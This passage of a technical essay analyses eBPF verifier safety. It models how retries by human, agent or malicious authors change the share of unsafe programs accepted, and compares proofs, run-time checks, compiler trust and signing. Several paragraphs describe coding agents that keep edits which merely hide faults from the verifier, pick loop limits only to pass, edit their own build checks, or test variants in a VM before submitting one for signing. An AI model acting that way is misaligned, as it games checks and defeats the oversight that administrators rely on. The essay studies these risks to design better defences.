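S / (1 − S) = u / (1 − u) × f / a

In the example, the stricter verifier does better only if f falls below 0.0005. Some of the real verifier's refusals probably don't improve safety. It discards the range of a variable whose stack address is not divisible by 8, and it is hard to see which unsafe programs this catches. But bugs in new analysis that raises a can also raise f, as the 13 bugs in BCF's proof checker did.

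If the verifier were sound, f would be 0, so S would also be 0 however many variants an author tried, and the fourth premise would be true without qualification. If f is above 0, whether the premise holds depends on how the author makes the next attempt.

Suppose the author starts afresh after each refusal, so that u, f and a are the same every time, and stops at the first acceptance. Each attempt has a chance p = u·f + (1 − u)·a of acceptance. The chance that the first accepted program is unsafe is

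u·f + (1 − p)·u·f + (1 − p)²·u·f + … = u·f / p = S

Independent retries don't change the share of accepted programs that are unsafe, but they raise the number, because every task now ends with an accepted program. For 100,000 tasks, the more permissive verifier in the example accepts about 31 unsafe programs and the stricter one about 62. Authors need an average of 1.6 attempts with the first and 3.1 with the second.

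The result holds for each task separately, but not for a mixture of easy and hard ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied models that generated code repeatedly until it passed human-written unit tests. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, which left the hard ones, where a wrong program was more likely to pass the tests. With a penalty for such programs, further attempts soon brought little benefit and then did harm.

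The formula shows the same effect. Suppose half the tasks are easy (u = 0.1) and half are hard (u = 0.9), with f = 0.001 and a = 0.8 for both. After one attempt at each task, 0.12 per cent of the accepted programs are unsafe. If the author keeps trying until every task has an accepted program, the share rises to 0.56 per cent, because nearly all the easy tasks are finished early and the later acceptances come from the hard ones.

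The false-acceptance rate can also depend on which model writes the programs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed on three sets of programming tasks that a model's single-attempt accuracy correlates strongly with how often its wrong programs pass. Unit tests miss far more than a kernel verifier should, so these studies indicate the direction of the effect rather than its size.

### Authors that learn from refusals

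A coding agent doesn't start afresh. It reads the error and changes the program, and the change can push the unsafe share either way. With a still at 0.8:

| How later attempts differ | u | f | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.03% |
| The author corrects real faults | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.007% |
| The remaining faults are harder for the verifier to detect | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.3% |

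The outcome in the last row can occur without bad intentions. An agent that keeps any edit that makes the error message disappear will keep edits that remove the fault and also edits that leave it in place but undetected. The second kind is rare if the verifier has few bugs, but it has more chances to occur over many attempts.

Better error messages should favour the second row. Fink and colleagues want their proof generator to report whether it has found an input on which the program fails or only lacks a fact needed to complete the proof. A programmer who receives a failing input knows that the program needs a repair. If only a fact is missing, the programmer can try to supply it without changing the program's behaviour.

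A malicious author submits only unsafe programs, so u is 1 and every accepted program is unsafe. What matters then is the chance that at least one of n different programs passes. If the outcomes are independent, this chance is 1 − (1 − f)^n, or 63 per cent for f = 0.001 and n = 1,000. Rejections slow such an author down very little when each attempt takes a fraction of a second.

### Limits designed for human authors

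Strict loop rules are older than eBPF, and their defenders expected people to follow them. In *The Power of Ten*, Holzmann (2006) set out ten rules for safety-critical C code at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The second requires every loop to have a fixed upper bound that a checking tool can prove trivially. If the tool can't prove the bound, the code breaks the rule, even if the loop always ends. For a loop that follows a linked list, Holzmann recommends adding an explicit limit and returning an error if the loop exceeds it.

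Another rule limits functions to about 60 lines, so that each fits on a sheet of paper. Holzmann kept the list to ten rules because developers ignored longer lists. Developers at the laboratory were reluctant at first but often found that the rules made their code clearer and easier to analyse, although this is based on experience rather than measurements.

Holzmann also wanted developers to rewrite code that triggers an analyser's warning even when the warning is wrong, because many had dismissed a warning as mistaken and discovered much later that it was right. In eBPF projects, however, Jia and colleagues found that rewriting for the verifier often made good code worse. The results probably differ because Holzmann's rules cover things a C programmer can see, such as whether a loop has a limit, while the verifier's rules can also depend on where the compiler stores a variable or which register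 it uses for a pointer, which the programmer can't see.

A language model needs no discipline to add a limit to a loop, so a reader can infer less from the limit. A person who limits a list to 64 entries has normally thought about the list, whereas a model may write 8,000,000 because the verifier accepts it. Both loops obey Holzmann's rule, but the second can run far too long, and a reader learns nothing from the number. A compiler like Capsule can turn a recursive function into steps that are easy to verify but hard for a person to follow. The old limit of 4,096 instructions kept programs fairly short, but a model can easily fill a limit of a million with code that nobody will read.

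Holzmann anticipated one way to satisfy a rule without serving its purpose. His fifth rule sets a minimum average of two assertions (tests for conditions that should never occur) per function. Assertions that a tool can prove will never fail don't count, so a developer can't meet the quota by writing `assert(true)`. Such precautions matter more when the code's author optimises for acceptance.

The verifier's rules also assume good intentions. Jia and colleagues cite the assumption in eBPF's development that "the intent of a BPF program is known". An administrator who asks an agent for a packet filter knows what the filter is for, but has to read or test the program to find out whether it does that.

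### Which policy suits which author

Kernel developers can respond to false rejections in several ways, and each suits particular authors and threats.

| Policy | Author | Threat | What has to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the verifier strict and accept proofs | Anyone with the time and tools to produce a proof, including strangers | Malicious or careless programs | The safety conditions and the proof checker |
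| Admit more programs and check them as they run | Administrators and the agents they supervise | Accidental faults and overlong runs | The inserted checks and the clean-up code |
| Trust a safe-language compiler | A team that controls how its programs are built | Accidental faults in large programs | The compiler, its library and the run-time support |

Proofs offer the most protection against a hostile author. Fink describes the verifier as eBPF's security boundary, which has to judge untrusted programs. In the Munich design, the kernel must trust neither the compiler nor the proof generator. Its checker accepts only a fixed set of reasoning steps and limits how much work a proof can require. In the formula, a correct proof system raises a and leaves f unchanged. This policy suits machine authors well, because a solver can produce hundreds of tedious steps. Proofs about a program's memory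 accesses would not by themselves make it safe to let strangers load programs, though. Jia and colleagues note that verification can't completely prevent Spectre attacks without greatly reducing speed and compatibility.

Supporters of run-time checks see the rejection of a safe program as a bug in the verifier, which the program's author should not have to work around. Starovoitov's Rust plan goes in this direction. This approach suits an agent that makes honest mistakes on its owner's machine, since a faulty program stops before it damages the kernel. The unsafe share S is then a poor measure of risk, because the approach deliberately lets some programs that could misbehave load and uses the checks to contain them. The drawback is that a program can stop after it has loaded, on an input that no test covered.

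Trusting a compiler, as Rex does, helps most with large programs, and Jia and colleagues argue that a compiler is easier to update than a kernel when somebody finds a bug. But the kernel then depends on how the program was built. For example, Rex has to forbid `core::mem::forget`, which Rust classifies as safe, because a program could use it to avoid releasing a kernel resource. Rex enforces this ban with Rust's linter, which scans source code for forbidden patterns. An author who controls the build could switch that check off, so trusting the compiler doesn't suit programs written by strangers or by an agent that may edit its own build files.

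A machine's owner can combine these policies and can also restrict who loads programs. On 31 December 2025 Maciej Żenczykowski, a Google developer, proposed a setting that would block all loading of eBPF programs once a machine had started from signed software. Żenczykowski thought it unrealistic to expect the verifier to become completely secure, and wanted to guarantee that only signed programs could run, which Android already requires. Starovoitov answered that loading already needs a special permission when administrators disable unprivileged access, and recommended using existing access controls instead. Żenczykowski objected that disabling that access also stops less privileged software from creating maps, and that some processes have to keep the broad administrator permission, which also lets them load programs.

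A lock of this kind would stop an agent from trying variants on the machine, but the agent could still try them in a virtual machine with the same kernel and submit for signing only the one that passed. The verifier would produce the same result in both places, so its acceptance on the real machine would add no evidence. The signature adds protection only if the person or tool that signs checks the program in some other way.
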